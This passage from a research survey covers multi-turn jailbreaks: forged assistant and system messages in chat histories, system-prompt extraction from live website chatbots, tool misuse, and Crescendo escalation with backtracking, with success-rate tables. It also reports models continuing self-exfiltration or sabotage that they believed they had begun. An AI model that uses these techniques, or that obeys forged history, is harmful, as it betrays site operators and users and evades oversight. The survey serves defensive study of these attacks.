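Under this rule, a model that complies in 10% of runs would be counted as completing a task 41% of the time, and one that complies in 20% of runs would be counted as doing so 67% of the time. The true inflation is probably much smaller than in these examples, since most tasks succeeded on the first run, but it can't be calculated because the paper doesn't report per-run rates. The rule is a reasonable measure of risk because an attacker can try again, but it's a poor basis for comparison with studies that allow only one try.

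The results on Llama-3.1-8B are hard to compare. Meng and colleagues' forged half-finished reply failed every time on this model with one attempt per task, while the Context Compliance Attack completed all ten tasks. An edited list might be far more effective than a typed dialogue, but the difference might also come from easier tasks, a different judge, four extra tries or a better-written forgery.

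In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang and colleagues ran the Context Compliance Attack and three other multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack, Red Queen and Speak Easy, starting from the same 200 harmful requests. They pooled the resulting conversations to build a safety test and gave no separate success rate for the Context Compliance Attack, so these results don't show whether it beat the other three. A random selection from the pool succeeded 46% of the time on average across ten models. A selection favouring conversations that had already worked on several of four small open models averaged 78%.

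The test replays each stored conversation to every model, including the assistant's replies, so a model is often given earlier replies that a different model wrote. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues checked whether this mattered for Speak Easy, an attack that splits a harmful question into parts that look innocent. They saw no notable difference between models given their own earlier replies and models given another model's, though they tested only this attack and four small models.

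### The asymmetric safety alignment hypothesis

Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, blame safety training for models going along with offers they never made. In their version of the attack, the forged assistant message contains the harmful instruction itself, and the user's last message is a bland request to go ahead.

Their argument starts from how developers train models to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the sample conversations show a user asking for something harmful and an assistant declining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several replies to such a request, and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Either way, the danger comes from the user, while the assistant's text is the example to imitate. The model therefore learns to make

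P(refusal | role = user, content is harmful)

high. It gets little or no practice at a second task, which Duan and Qian write roughly as

P(self-correction | role = assistant, content is harmful and not in the real history).

They call this imbalance "asymmetric safety alignment" and compare it to a website that checks a password at login and then trusts every later request in the session.

Duan and Qian's own experiment barely supports the idea. The abstract reports a much higher success rate than jailbreaks in the user's turn, on one Gemini image-generation model. But the results section has only a few sample images and no success rates, baseline or any of the promised ablations. The conclusion section reads "Work in progress". Duan and Qian also didn't examine any training data, so the account of what the training leaves out is an inference from how the methods generally work.

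The Context Compliance results fit the hypothesis that training has made models suspicious of users in particular. They also fit a simpler explanation, that a model tends to continue a text consistently and an accepted offer is usually followed by delivery. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the harmful text the same and change only whether it is labeled as the user's or the assistant's. If the hypothesis is right, the text should be more effective under the assistant label.

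Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 offers better support. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts the card's finding that when the model believed it had already begun an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control, it generally continued. Anthropic called this a form of "over-deference" to a past instance of the model, and found that ordinary training did little to penalise it.

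Newer models seem less likely to go along with a fabricated history. *Prefill Awareness* gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which they had apparently already begun serious misconduct as AI agents, such as sabotaging research. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92%, compared with about 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, release date predicted the result better than size did. Whatever the reason for the change, Duan and Qian's claim that a model has no learned way to question its supposed past looks too strong for these recent models.

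Their second formula also contains a condition that a model can't check, because the model has no record of the real history. It can only look for signs that a reply isn't its own, or decline to build on harmful content no matter who wrote it.

### Recognising a forged reply

*Prefill Awareness*, published in June 2026, measured both abilities. Most of its experiments used harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee, to keep ordinary refusals out of the results. The researchers began with 1,527 questions and kept only those that a given model answered the same way in seven wordings. Eight models had enough stable preferences to qualify: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

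The researchers then tampered with the conversation by writing either the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. The last of these is history injection. In one trial, the assistant said in a forged reply that it preferred a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden, and the user then asked for a final answer. Claude Opus 4.5, which had always chosen wildflowers, switched back to them. It explained that its first answer, the forged one, had leaned towards what people conventionally value.

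The model resisted the forged answer by returning to its usual preference, but it didn't detect the forgery. It treated the answer as its own and made up a reason for having given it.

To measure detection, the researchers asked each model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. They scored the answers by

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of forged texts flagged + share of genuine texts accepted),

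on which guessing scores 50%. When the forged reply went against its preference, Opus 4.5 flagged 9% of the forgeries and none of the genuine replies, for a score of about 55%. It did better when the researchers had written the start of its reasoning or its answer, flagging 34% and 35%. A complete earlier turn was the hardest kind of tampering for it to notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek flagged almost nothing of any kind.

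Opus 4.5's ability to detect forged replies depended heavily on how it was prompted. The standard question included a warning that an attacker might have inserted text. When the researchers asked only whether the model had written every word of its earlier turns, it performed near chance on forged replies. When they let it reason first, or explained how such tampering works and what signs to look for, its balanced accuracy rose to between 69% and 72% on forged replies that opposed its preferences.

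Warning the model in the system message before it answered also helped. Depending on the kind of tampering, the warning raised Opus 4.5's detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45. But it also caused some misplaced suspicion, as the model moved away from a genuine earlier reply in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

Detection depended heavily on style. When a different model reworded the inserted text without changing its position, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold, while its resistance hardly changed. Forgers can also evade detection by imitating the target's style, using examples from a short chat with it. When the researchers supplied five of Opus 4.5's real answers as a style guide, its detection of forged replies fell from 9% to zero.

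Resistance depended much more on whether the model disagreed with the inserted text. Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in about a third of the trials with an opposing forged reply, usually without flagging the forgery. On another set of questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking, resistance to tampered reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but balanced accuracy in detecting the tampering fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. In one case, a forged reply condemned a user for waking a niece in time for school. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict and attributed the earlier one to its own overthinking.

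This is mildly encouraging for defending against history injection. A model can turn down a forged offer without recognizing it as forged, if it objects strongly enough to what comes next. The taste questions probably understate how often a model would refuse something dangerous, but they don't show how often it would. A model may also object little to an attacker who wants only a discount code.

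The detection result was very different for the transcripts of misconduct, where Opus 4.5 answered "not me" 88% of the time when asked whether it had written the earlier messages. The researchers had no transcripts in which the model had actually misbehaved, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own misconduct. Other experiments in the study also suggest caution. Some models were more likely to claim authorship of successful coding work than of failures, and Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden tags that the testing software had accidentally left in the messages.

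In a separate experiment, researchers showed the same 198 conversations to 14 models. They replaced one assistant reply, usually with text from another model, and asked for the probability that someone had inserted or edited it. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen replacement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, Opus 4.5 0.75 and GPT-5.2 0.66. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.34, so they tended to rate the originals as more suspicious. The tested models hadn't written the originals, so the scores measure how well a model spots a reply that doesn't match the rest of the conversation, which isn't quite the same as recognising its own writing.

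In a real attack, nobody asks the model whether its history is genuine. When the researchers told the same 14 models just to continue the conversation, each mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. When asked about one conversation that contained an obviously misplaced reply about a piece of software, Claude Sonnet 4 had put the probability of tampering at 100%. When told to continue that conversation, it returned to the original subject and didn't mention the misplaced reply.

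## Website chatbots: the same instruction sent as user, assistant and system

In November 2025, Kaya and colleagues published a comparison close to the control that the Context Compliance study lacked. They gave 11 models the same instruction as a user message, as a forged assistant message and, where the API allowed it, as a forged system message. They also tried forged messages on live websites, where any visitor can be the attacker.

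### Plugins that trust the browser

A small business can add a chatbot to its website by installing a plugin, which passes visitors' questions to a commercial model. Seven of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined were made for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and the other ten work on any site. To find out who used them, the researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces of the plugins' code. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive. These included the sites of universities, local governments and international airports. When the researchers checked 200 sites by hand, they got answers from the chatbots on 125.

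Browsers normally use HTTP, which is stateless like the models' APIs, so a plugin has to keep the conversation somewhere between requests. Three of the 17 plugins hold a connection open and keep the conversation with it, and six store it on a server or with the model provider. The other eight leave it in the visitor's browser. They were on about 8,000 of the websites, and none of these eight plugins checked that the history the browser sent back was genuine.

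All eight of these plugins accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. The model received a forged system message alongside the site's own instructions and had no way to tell which of the two the site had written. Site owners had little chance of noticing, because the plugins' dashboards left out system messages and showed the chatbot's standard greeting even when an attacker had overwritten it. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the plugins' developers may not have known the recommended security practices for language models.

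### Three hundred live chatbots

The researchers ran a field test on 300 websites chosen at random from those using the most widely used plugin. They tried to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt, the system message that holds the site's instructions and, in the earlier example, the shop's discount code. Every request included the researchers' contact details, and site owners could opt out.

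When the researchers simply asked for the system prompt in a user message, 1% of the chatbots revealed it. They then forged an earlier message saying that engineers were debugging the chatbot and telling it to show its instructions on request, and followed it with a short user message making that request. When the forged message was in the system role, 56% of the chatbots revealed their prompts, and when it was in the assistant role, 55% did. Altogether, 219 chatbots (73%) leaked their prompts at least once.

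The plain request lacked the debugging story, so the jump from 1% to 55% doesn't measure the effect of the label alone. A visitor who typed the whole story into the message box might also have had some success. The plain request is also about the weakest attack, since providers train models to refuse it. Wallace and colleagues included such requests in their training data, and their model's defence against this kind of extraction improved by 63%.

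The two forged versions make a fairer comparison because they used the same words, and their success rates were almost the same. However, the three percentages imply that about 38% of the chatbots were vulnerable to both versions and about 35% to only one. An attacker who failed with one label would have succeeded with the other about four times in ten, although retrying with the same label might have helped as much.

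The researchers couldn't see the real system prompts, so they counted a leak when a reply contained at least three sentences that read like part of a system prompt. A model could have invented these sentences, but this probably seldom happened, because 76% of the recovered prompts contained more than four-fifths of a template that the plugin's developer offered to its customers, and 31% were exact copies.

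That also means most of the leaked prompts held no secrets. A dispute over the train company Eurostar's chatbot also concerned whether its security flaws were harmful. Hackaday's *Great trains not so great AI chatbot security* (2026) explains that this chatbot, too, received the whole conversation from the browser, but its safeguards checked only the latest message, so a visitor could send something harmless and hide the attack in an earlier message. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, Eurostar says that customer data was never at risk and that it has since dealt with the flaws. *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, whose author works on a tool for testing language models, argues that most of what the security firm Pen Test Partners reported wasn't a vulnerability, because the firm hadn't demonstrated stolen data, unauthorised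 actions or harm to other users.

By that standard, most of the 219 leaks were minor. But a site that keeps a password or a discount code in its system prompt would leak it in the same way. Some chatbots can also use tools such as web search, appointment booking or order tracking. The researchers found 144 of these on the same plugin in April 2025, only two months after it introduced tools.

### One instruction under three labels

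For the controlled experiment, Kaya and colleagues built a chatbot for a water bottle shop, using 35 product pages from a real shop. They ran it on 11 models, all now old: five from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4) and three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro).

They gave the attacker three goals. The first was again to extract the system prompt. The second was to divert the chatbot to a different task, in this case writing a short, harmless computer program. Somebody might do this to use a model at a bottle shop's expense, and criminals have already resold access to other people's models. The third was to misuse a tool that let the chatbot notify staff in a particular channel of Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a customer mentioned certain topics. The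 attacker tried to make it post a suspicious web address in a company-wide channel.

The researchers also varied the site's own system prompt. The weak version told the chatbot to act as a sales agent but set no firm limits. The strict version forbade tasks outside that role, and a third version also banned coding by name. They based the weak and strict versions on templates they had found on 36% and 33% of the live sites, respectively. They ran each combination of model, goal, system prompt and label ten times.

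With the weak prompt, the instruction to write a program succeeded an average of 9.8 times out of ten as a system message, 5.9 as an assistant message and 1.0 as a user message. (The paper's text puts the user figure at approximately 20%, but its table gives 10%.) The system average covers only OpenAI's five models, because Anthropic's and Google's APIs allowed only one system message, at the very start. The other two averages cover all 11 models. The table compares the labels within each provider.

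| Goal and system prompt | OpenAI: system | OpenAI: assistant | OpenAI: user | Anthropic: assistant | Anthropic: user | Google: assistant | Google: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the prompt, weak | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Reveal the prompt, strict | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Reveal the prompt, coding ban | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| Write a program, weak | 9.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
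| Write a program, strict | 6.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Write a program, coding ban | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Misuse the tool, weak | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Misuse the tool, strict | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Misuse the tool, coding ban | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

OpenAI's models never followed the instruction to write a program when it was sent as a user message, but they followed it about half the time as an assistant message and nearly always as a system message. Kaya and colleagues summarise the advantage of forging messages as three- to eightfold, but a ratio is an awkward measure when the starting rate is zero.

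The label's effect is even clearer in Google's results for revealing the system prompt. With the weak prompt, the user message worked 8.3 times out of ten, more often than the forged assistant message. With the strict prompt, the user message never worked, but the forged message worked 9.7 times out of ten. Attacks typed into the chat window are sent as user messages, so a site owner who tested the strict prompt that way would have concluded that it worked.

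The comparison with user messages is flawed because more than the label changed. The forged versions put the instruction in its own message, followed by a user message with the request, while the user version put both in one message. Some of the difference might therefore come from splitting the attack in two, which the researchers could have tested by sending two user messages in a row. Only the label changed between the system and assistant versions. For OpenAI's models, the system label worked better in every row of the table, although the two labels had worked equally well on the live websites. The researchers didn't know which models those websites used.

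The averages are also less precise than ten runs per model would suggest. Most models obeyed a message either nearly every time or hardly ever, so an average mainly reflects how many models complied. For example, Anthropic's 3.3 for writing a program under the weak prompt comes entirely from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which complied all ten times, while the two Sonnet models never did. Each goal had only one main wording, which the researchers picked from five after trials on some of the models. In smaller tests with two other styles of instruction, forging still raised success rates by up to three times. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions worked worst, probably because providers train models to resist that familiar phrase.

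### When the label or the system prompt made little difference

Forging an assistant message adds nothing when a model already obeys the user. Google's models posted the attacker's address all ten times after an ordinary user message, whatever the system prompt, so a forged message couldn't do better. Anthropic's models resisted the other two goals well but were much easier to turn against the tool, even with user messages.

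Stricter system prompts did help stop attackers from diverting the chatbot to another task. When the system prompt banned coding, the forged system message's success on OpenAI's models fell from 9.8 to 2.4. The forged assistant message stopped working on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but still worked more than half the time on Google's.

The same prompts gave no protection against misuse of the tool. On OpenAI's models, the forged system message's success rose from 3.0 under the weak prompt to 6.0 under the one with the coding ban, and on Anthropic's models the forged assistant message's success rose from 7.3 to 10. Kaya and colleagues conclude that hardening the system prompt and hardening a tool's instructions are largely separate tasks. That would explain why the stricter prompts didn't help, but not why the attacks became more successful. With so few models, one or two unusual ones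 could account for part of the rise.

The researchers then had a language model add explicit rules to the tool's instructions, such as to use only the channel and topics already configured. With these rules, attacks succeeded 40–75% less often. The conference committee that accepted the paper noted that these defences might not work against an attacker who adapts to them.

### Why a false label defeats the hierarchy

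The instruction hierarchy depends on accurate role labels. Wallace and colleagues describe training examples in which the hostile instruction arrives in a user's message or a web search result, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen it. Kaya and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change "user" to "system" puts the same instruction where the model hasn't been trained to resist it. They call this a distribution shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on.

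Obeying a forged system message may be the correct behaviour under the providers' rules. Genuine system messages can conflict, so a model needs a way to choose between them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets a later instruction replace an earlier one of the same authority, and Anthropic also gives later system messages precedence. A model that followed these rules perfectly would follow the attacker's instruction instead of the shop's. Under the weak prompt, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini never wrote the program when the instruction came in an assistant message and always did when it came in a system message, which matches the rules. The coding ban worked better than expected under these rules, so an explicit earlier prohibition evidently still has some effect.

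*When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that runs models as agents, argues that models would learn to trust the system label even without special training. Much of their training data consists of recorded conversations in which the assistant almost always does what the system prompt asks. Newer models then learn from conversations that older ones produced, which strengthens the habit. If so, it becomes more important for the application to label messages correctly as models get better at following the hierarchy.

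This doesn't explain why a forged assistant message worked better than a user message, since the hierarchy ranks assistant messages lower. The forged message was also an order to the chatbot, placed in the chatbot's own turn, rather than a record of consent like the offer in the Context Compliance Attack.

One explanation is again that models are trained to resist orders from users and tools but seldom orders in their own replies. Duan and Qian's hypothesis predicts this result, which is better evidence for it than their own, though the instruction here broke a shop's rules and wasn't harmful in itself. Alternatively, a model that sees a new role announced in its own turn may just continue in that role. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

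The role a model perceives also seems to matter even when the label is accurate. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent with commands planted in tool results, Ye and colleagues found that the model obeyed a command more often when its internal activity marked the command more strongly as user text. Just stating in the planted text that it came from the user could shift this perception.

### Disclosure and repairs

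Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the developers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its own servers and introduced stricter system prompts, which also banned coding. The field results for that plugin therefore describe a flaw that its developer has since fixed.

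The developer of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but said that some customers' workflows rely on modifying messages. The plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts it.

When the paper came out, the other six developers had either not replied or not fixed the flaw. The number of websites using the seven plugins that remained vulnerable rose from about 3,800 in August 2024 to about 5,700 in April 2025.

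The security company Aikido reported the same weakness in older versions of Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. These versions silently accepted system messages in the conversation list, so if an application passed a visitor's input straight into that list, the visitor could override the developer's instructions. The SDK now rejects such messages unless the developer explicitly allows them. This check covers only system messages, so it wouldn't stop the forged assistant messages that worked on 55% of the live chatbots.

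Forged system messages have become possible on more models. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation stated that its API had no system role for messages in the conversation list, and a plugin that passed one on would usually get an error. Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, accept system messages partway through a conversation, with some limits on where they can appear. A website that switches to one of these models and still trusts the chat history sent by the browser could now let a visitor give instructions with the operator's authority.

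## Crescendo: escalation through replies the model really gives

An escalation attack has to go through the part of the conversation in which the model might refuse, whereas a forged history lets the attacker skip it. The best-known escalation attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, eleven months before the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker chats with the model normally, writes only user messages, and needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

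### Pointing back at the last answer

A Crescendo conversation opens with a general question about a subject close to the forbidden one. Each later message asks for a little more, usually by referring to something the model has just written. The shop customer who asked the chatbot to complete its own note was doing this. Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

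The Crescendo researchers tested how much the earlier turns matter with a mild example, in which Llama-2 70B writes a paragraph containing a swear word. The attack has three requests: a broad question about swearing, a question about one particular word, and a request for a paragraph using "it", meaning that word. This model's replies were usually refusals when they began with "I" and usually complied when they began with "Sure", so the researchers measured the probabilities of those two openings.

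With all three requests in order, the chance of compliance with the last one was 99.9%. Without the broad opening question, it was 17.3%. When the last request named the word instead of calling it "it", the chance fell below 1%. The word alone can't have triggered the refusal, because the second request also contained it and the model complied 99.99% of the time. Asking the model to carry on from its own text, without spelling out the task, seems to have made compliance more likely. But this was one example on one old model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

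The researchers also fed the model's second answer back to it one sentence at a time. Compliance generally became more likely with each added sentence, except where a sentence noted that the word was controversial. The probability still reached 100% when they deleted the most influential sentence, so the effect came from the accumulated text rather than any single sentence.

Filters that read only the user's messages have little evidence of an attack in such a conversation. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) collected 149 successful Crescendo conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, typically with three user messages each, and compared them with 2,000 real chats between people and chatbots. They used GradSafe, a detector that looks for a characteristic pattern that unsafe requests produce in a model's gradients, the signals used to adjust the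 model during training.

When GradSafe scored the user messages one at a time, it rated the attack as more suspicious than an ordinary chat in 50% of comparisons, the same as guessing. When it scored them three at a time, the figure fell to 31%, so it usually rated the attack as less suspicious. For multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, the figures were 81% and 76%. Some of the ordinary chats contained jailbreak attempts, which made the comparison harder. GradSafe also scored only the user messages, while the harmful material usually appeared in the model's replies, so the results provide little evidence about monitors that read the whole conversation.

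### The Contextual Interaction Attack

Crescendo had a close predecessor. In February 2024, Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*, described jailbreaking as a search for a rewording h of a harmful question ε that makes the reply

g(h(ε) | c)

as likely as possible to be harmful. Here g is the model and c is the context, meaning the conversation so far. According to Cheng and colleagues, existing jailbreaks varied h and left c empty. Their own method, the Contextual Interaction Attack, fills c with the model's answers to a few innocent-looking questions before it asks the real one. Meng and colleagues later made the same point about empty histories, but filled theirs with forged turns.

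The Contextual Interaction Attack adapts less than Crescendo. A second language model writes the preliminary questions in advance, usually two, and every target gets the same ones. Crescendo chooses each message after reading the latest reply.

Cheng and colleagues tested variations of their attack on Llama-2-13b, running each of 15 harmful requests twice. The standard version succeeded 87.6% of the time. Replacing the two relevant preliminary questions with random ones lowered the rate to 6.7%, so unrelated conversation didn't help. Sending both preliminary questions and the harmful request in a single prompt succeeded 40% of the time. The questions therefore had some effect without the model's replies, but the attack was much more effective when the model had answered them first.

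In another variation, the researchers collected the preliminary questions and answers and pasted them into one message with the harmful request. This worked 87.6% of the time with answers from Llama-2-13b itself and 93.3% with answers from Mixtral 8×7B, a model with weaker safeguards. The Mixtral version is very close to history injection, since the target receives replies it never wrote. These borrowed answers worked about as well as the model's own. The difference is about two successes in 30 trials, which is too small to show that they worked better.

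### Backing up after a refusal

If the model refuses partway through, the refusal normally stays in the history and can make the next refusal more likely. In Crescendo, the attacker avoids this by deleting the refused question from the conversation and trying a different one. Russinovich and colleagues did this by hand with the editing features of ChatGPT and Gemini, and started a new chat on services that had no such feature. Their automated version leaves the refused question out of the history it sends to the target but keeps a record of it for the attacker. It can do this up to ten times in a run.

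On GPT-4, the benefit of backtracking depended on the task. Without it, one political misinformation task succeeded in every run, but an extremist manifesto was hard to obtain. Allowing 20 rounds instead of ten partly made up for the lack of backtracking.

Backing up removes the refusal from the target's conversation history and lets the attacker learn from it. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested these effects separately with its own attack, which removes any exchange that fails to raise a judge's risk score, whether or not the model refused, and records why the exchange failed. With five attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 51.1% of requests, averaged over one test on GPT-4o and one on Llama-3-8B. When failed exchanges stayed in the conversation, the rate was 35.6%. When the attack removed them but kept no record of them, the rate was 36.1%, so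 removal alone barely helped.

Other researchers argue that multi-turn jailbreaks work mainly because they get many tries. Here, the versions with and without a record of failures had the same number of tries, but their success rates differed by 15 percentage points. Retrying was still a large part of the attack, since the judge rejected about half of all turns.

### Results on the models of 2024

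Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand on ten tasks and seven chat systems, with at most four attempts at each. It succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of the 69, a filter on Google's Gemini service blocked the finished answer, and the researchers confirmed the success by running the model without the filter.

They then automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the prompts and judge the answers. A second GPT-4 judge checked the first one's reasoning. This was needed because the first judge sometimes noted that an answer completed the task but didn't rate it a success, since the content broke safety rules. The main test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, with ten independent runs of up to ten rounds for each request.

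Crescendo succeeded in an average of 56.2% of runs on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. It succeeded at least once for 49 of the 50 requests on GPT-4 and for all 50 on Gemini Pro. The next-best averages were 40.0% on GPT-4, for a method that repeatedly rewords a single prompt, and 42.4% on Gemini Pro, for the Contextual Interaction Attack. The abstract gives Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 as 29–61%, which is the gap as a share of Crescendo's own success rate. The gap was 16 to 34 percentage points.

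Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded in only 37.0% of runs on GPT-4 but worked at least once on 86% of requests, so the results differ considerably depending on whether we count runs or requests. It was also at a disadvantage in this test, because the researchers had to take its examples from another dataset and use 100 of them instead of 128.

Two laboratories got quite different results with the Contextual Interaction Attack. Cheng and colleagues reported that it worked on 86% of the same set of requests with GPT-4. When Russinovich and colleagues ran it, 35.6% of runs succeeded, and 82% of requests succeeded at least once in ten runs. Cheng and colleagues had used a different model to write the questions and had people judge the answers.

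Some of Crescendo's successes involved no escalation. In a further test with 15 tasks and five models, the opening message alone succeeded in at least one run for 13 of the 75 task-model combinations. Other multi-turn attacks can also succeed on the first turn. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacker to hold multi-turn conversations, with a larger reward for early success, and the median success came on the first turn for all four target models. A multi-turn attack's success rate therefore doesn't show by itself that escalation helped.

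### The effect of budgets and judges

Zhang and colleagues built *MT-JailBench* to find out how much of the difference between published results comes from the attacks themselves. It divides every attack into five components:

- The strategy is the general plan, such as a persona or a sequence of topics.
- Prompt generation turns the plan into actual messages.
- Refinement rewrites a message that failed.
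- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, go back or stop.
- The evaluation function is the judge that decides whether an answer counts as a success.

They used 159 requests from HarmBench, another public collection, to compare Crescendo with four later attacks. Chain of Attack plans a series of prompts that get progressively closer in meaning to the harmful request. Foot-In-The-Door also plans its steps in advance, and inserts an intermediate one when the model refuses. ActorBreaker approaches the request through people or things connected with it, and X-Teaming has several models plan and carry out attacks under different personas.

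In the generous setting, each attack ran much as designed and could use up to 50 exchanges with the target, including retries. In the limited setting, every attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and couldn't restart. The researchers also scored the results either with each attack's usual judge or by requiring three judges to agree. Two of the three, taken from Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door, gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the third rated harmfulness on a five-point scale.

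| Attack | GPT-4o: generous budget, own judge | GPT-4o: limited budget, own judge | GPT-4o: generous budget, three judges | GPT-4o: limited budget, three judges | GPT-5: generous budget, own judge | GPT-5: limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
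| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |

Under the original conditions, Crescendo came fourth on GPT-4o and last on GPT-5. With the limited budget and all three judges, it came first on GPT-4o and second on GPT-5. Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 11.3%.

ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes on GPT-4o when the smaller budget kept it from starting again with a new approach. Foot-In-The-Door lost little from the smaller budget, but it lost most of its successes when the other judges had to agree. Crescendo did slightly better on GPT-4o with fewer exchanges, which is probably chance and suggests that differences of about five percentage points mean little.

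The three-judge test may underrate attacks that used lenient judges. An attack stops once its own judge reports a success. If Foot-In-The-Door's judge accepts a weak answer, the attack ends there, even if another message or two would have produced an answer that satisfied all three judges. Crescendo and X-Teaming used the stricter five-point judge to decide when to stop, so they were more likely to continue after a weak answer. The new ranking is fairer than the old one, but it still partly reflects which stopping judge each attack used.

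### The importance of prompt writing

Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with their counterparts from the other attacks, keeping the budget and judge fixed. Replacing the method of writing prompts lowered the success rate substantially. Changing refinement and flow control had more moderate effects.

A likely reason is that Crescendo and X-Teaming generate each message after the model's latest reply, using that reply, whereas the other three attacks plan their messages beforehand. This fits the experiment in which Llama-2 complied with a request that referred to its own answer but refused one that named the word. But the comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the prompt generators also differ in other ways, such as the instructions and examples they give the attacking model.

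A greater variety of plans did little to raise the final success rate. X-Teaming lists distinct strategies and tries them in turn, while Crescendo uses the same strategy every time and relies on randomness in the attacking model's output. Over 15 runs with the same refinement and flow control, the two ways of writing prompts reached similar success rates, but Crescendo's did so sooner.

The researchers also combined Crescendo's prompt writing with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. With a controlled budget and only the five-point judge, the combination beat both of its sources on 19 of 21 models. These are some of the newer ones, with GPT-4o for comparison:

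| Model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% | 82.4% |

The two Claude models were the exceptions, and plain Crescendo worked best on both. Developers have since released stronger successors to most of the models in the table, but an attack from 2024 still worked on at least a fifth of requests for every model listed, and on well over half for some.

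### Why published rates still disagree

Later studies have reported much lower rates for Crescendo. Novikova and colleagues allowed up to 20 queries per run and found that it succeeded on no more than 12.2% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, even with five runs per request. Zhang and colleagues reported rates of 65% to 79% for the same model. The gap is even wider for small Llama models. Sheta and colleagues succeeded on 149 of 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, and the other 51 runs crashed before they finished. Novikova and colleagues' highest rate on its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, was 3.3%.

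Novikova and colleagues used two Mistral models from February 2024 to write the prompts. If prompt writing matters as much as *MT-JailBench* suggests, a weak attacking model could account for much of the gap. But the judges and the selection of requests also differed, so the whole gap can't be confidently attributed to the attacking model. For reasons like these, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks.

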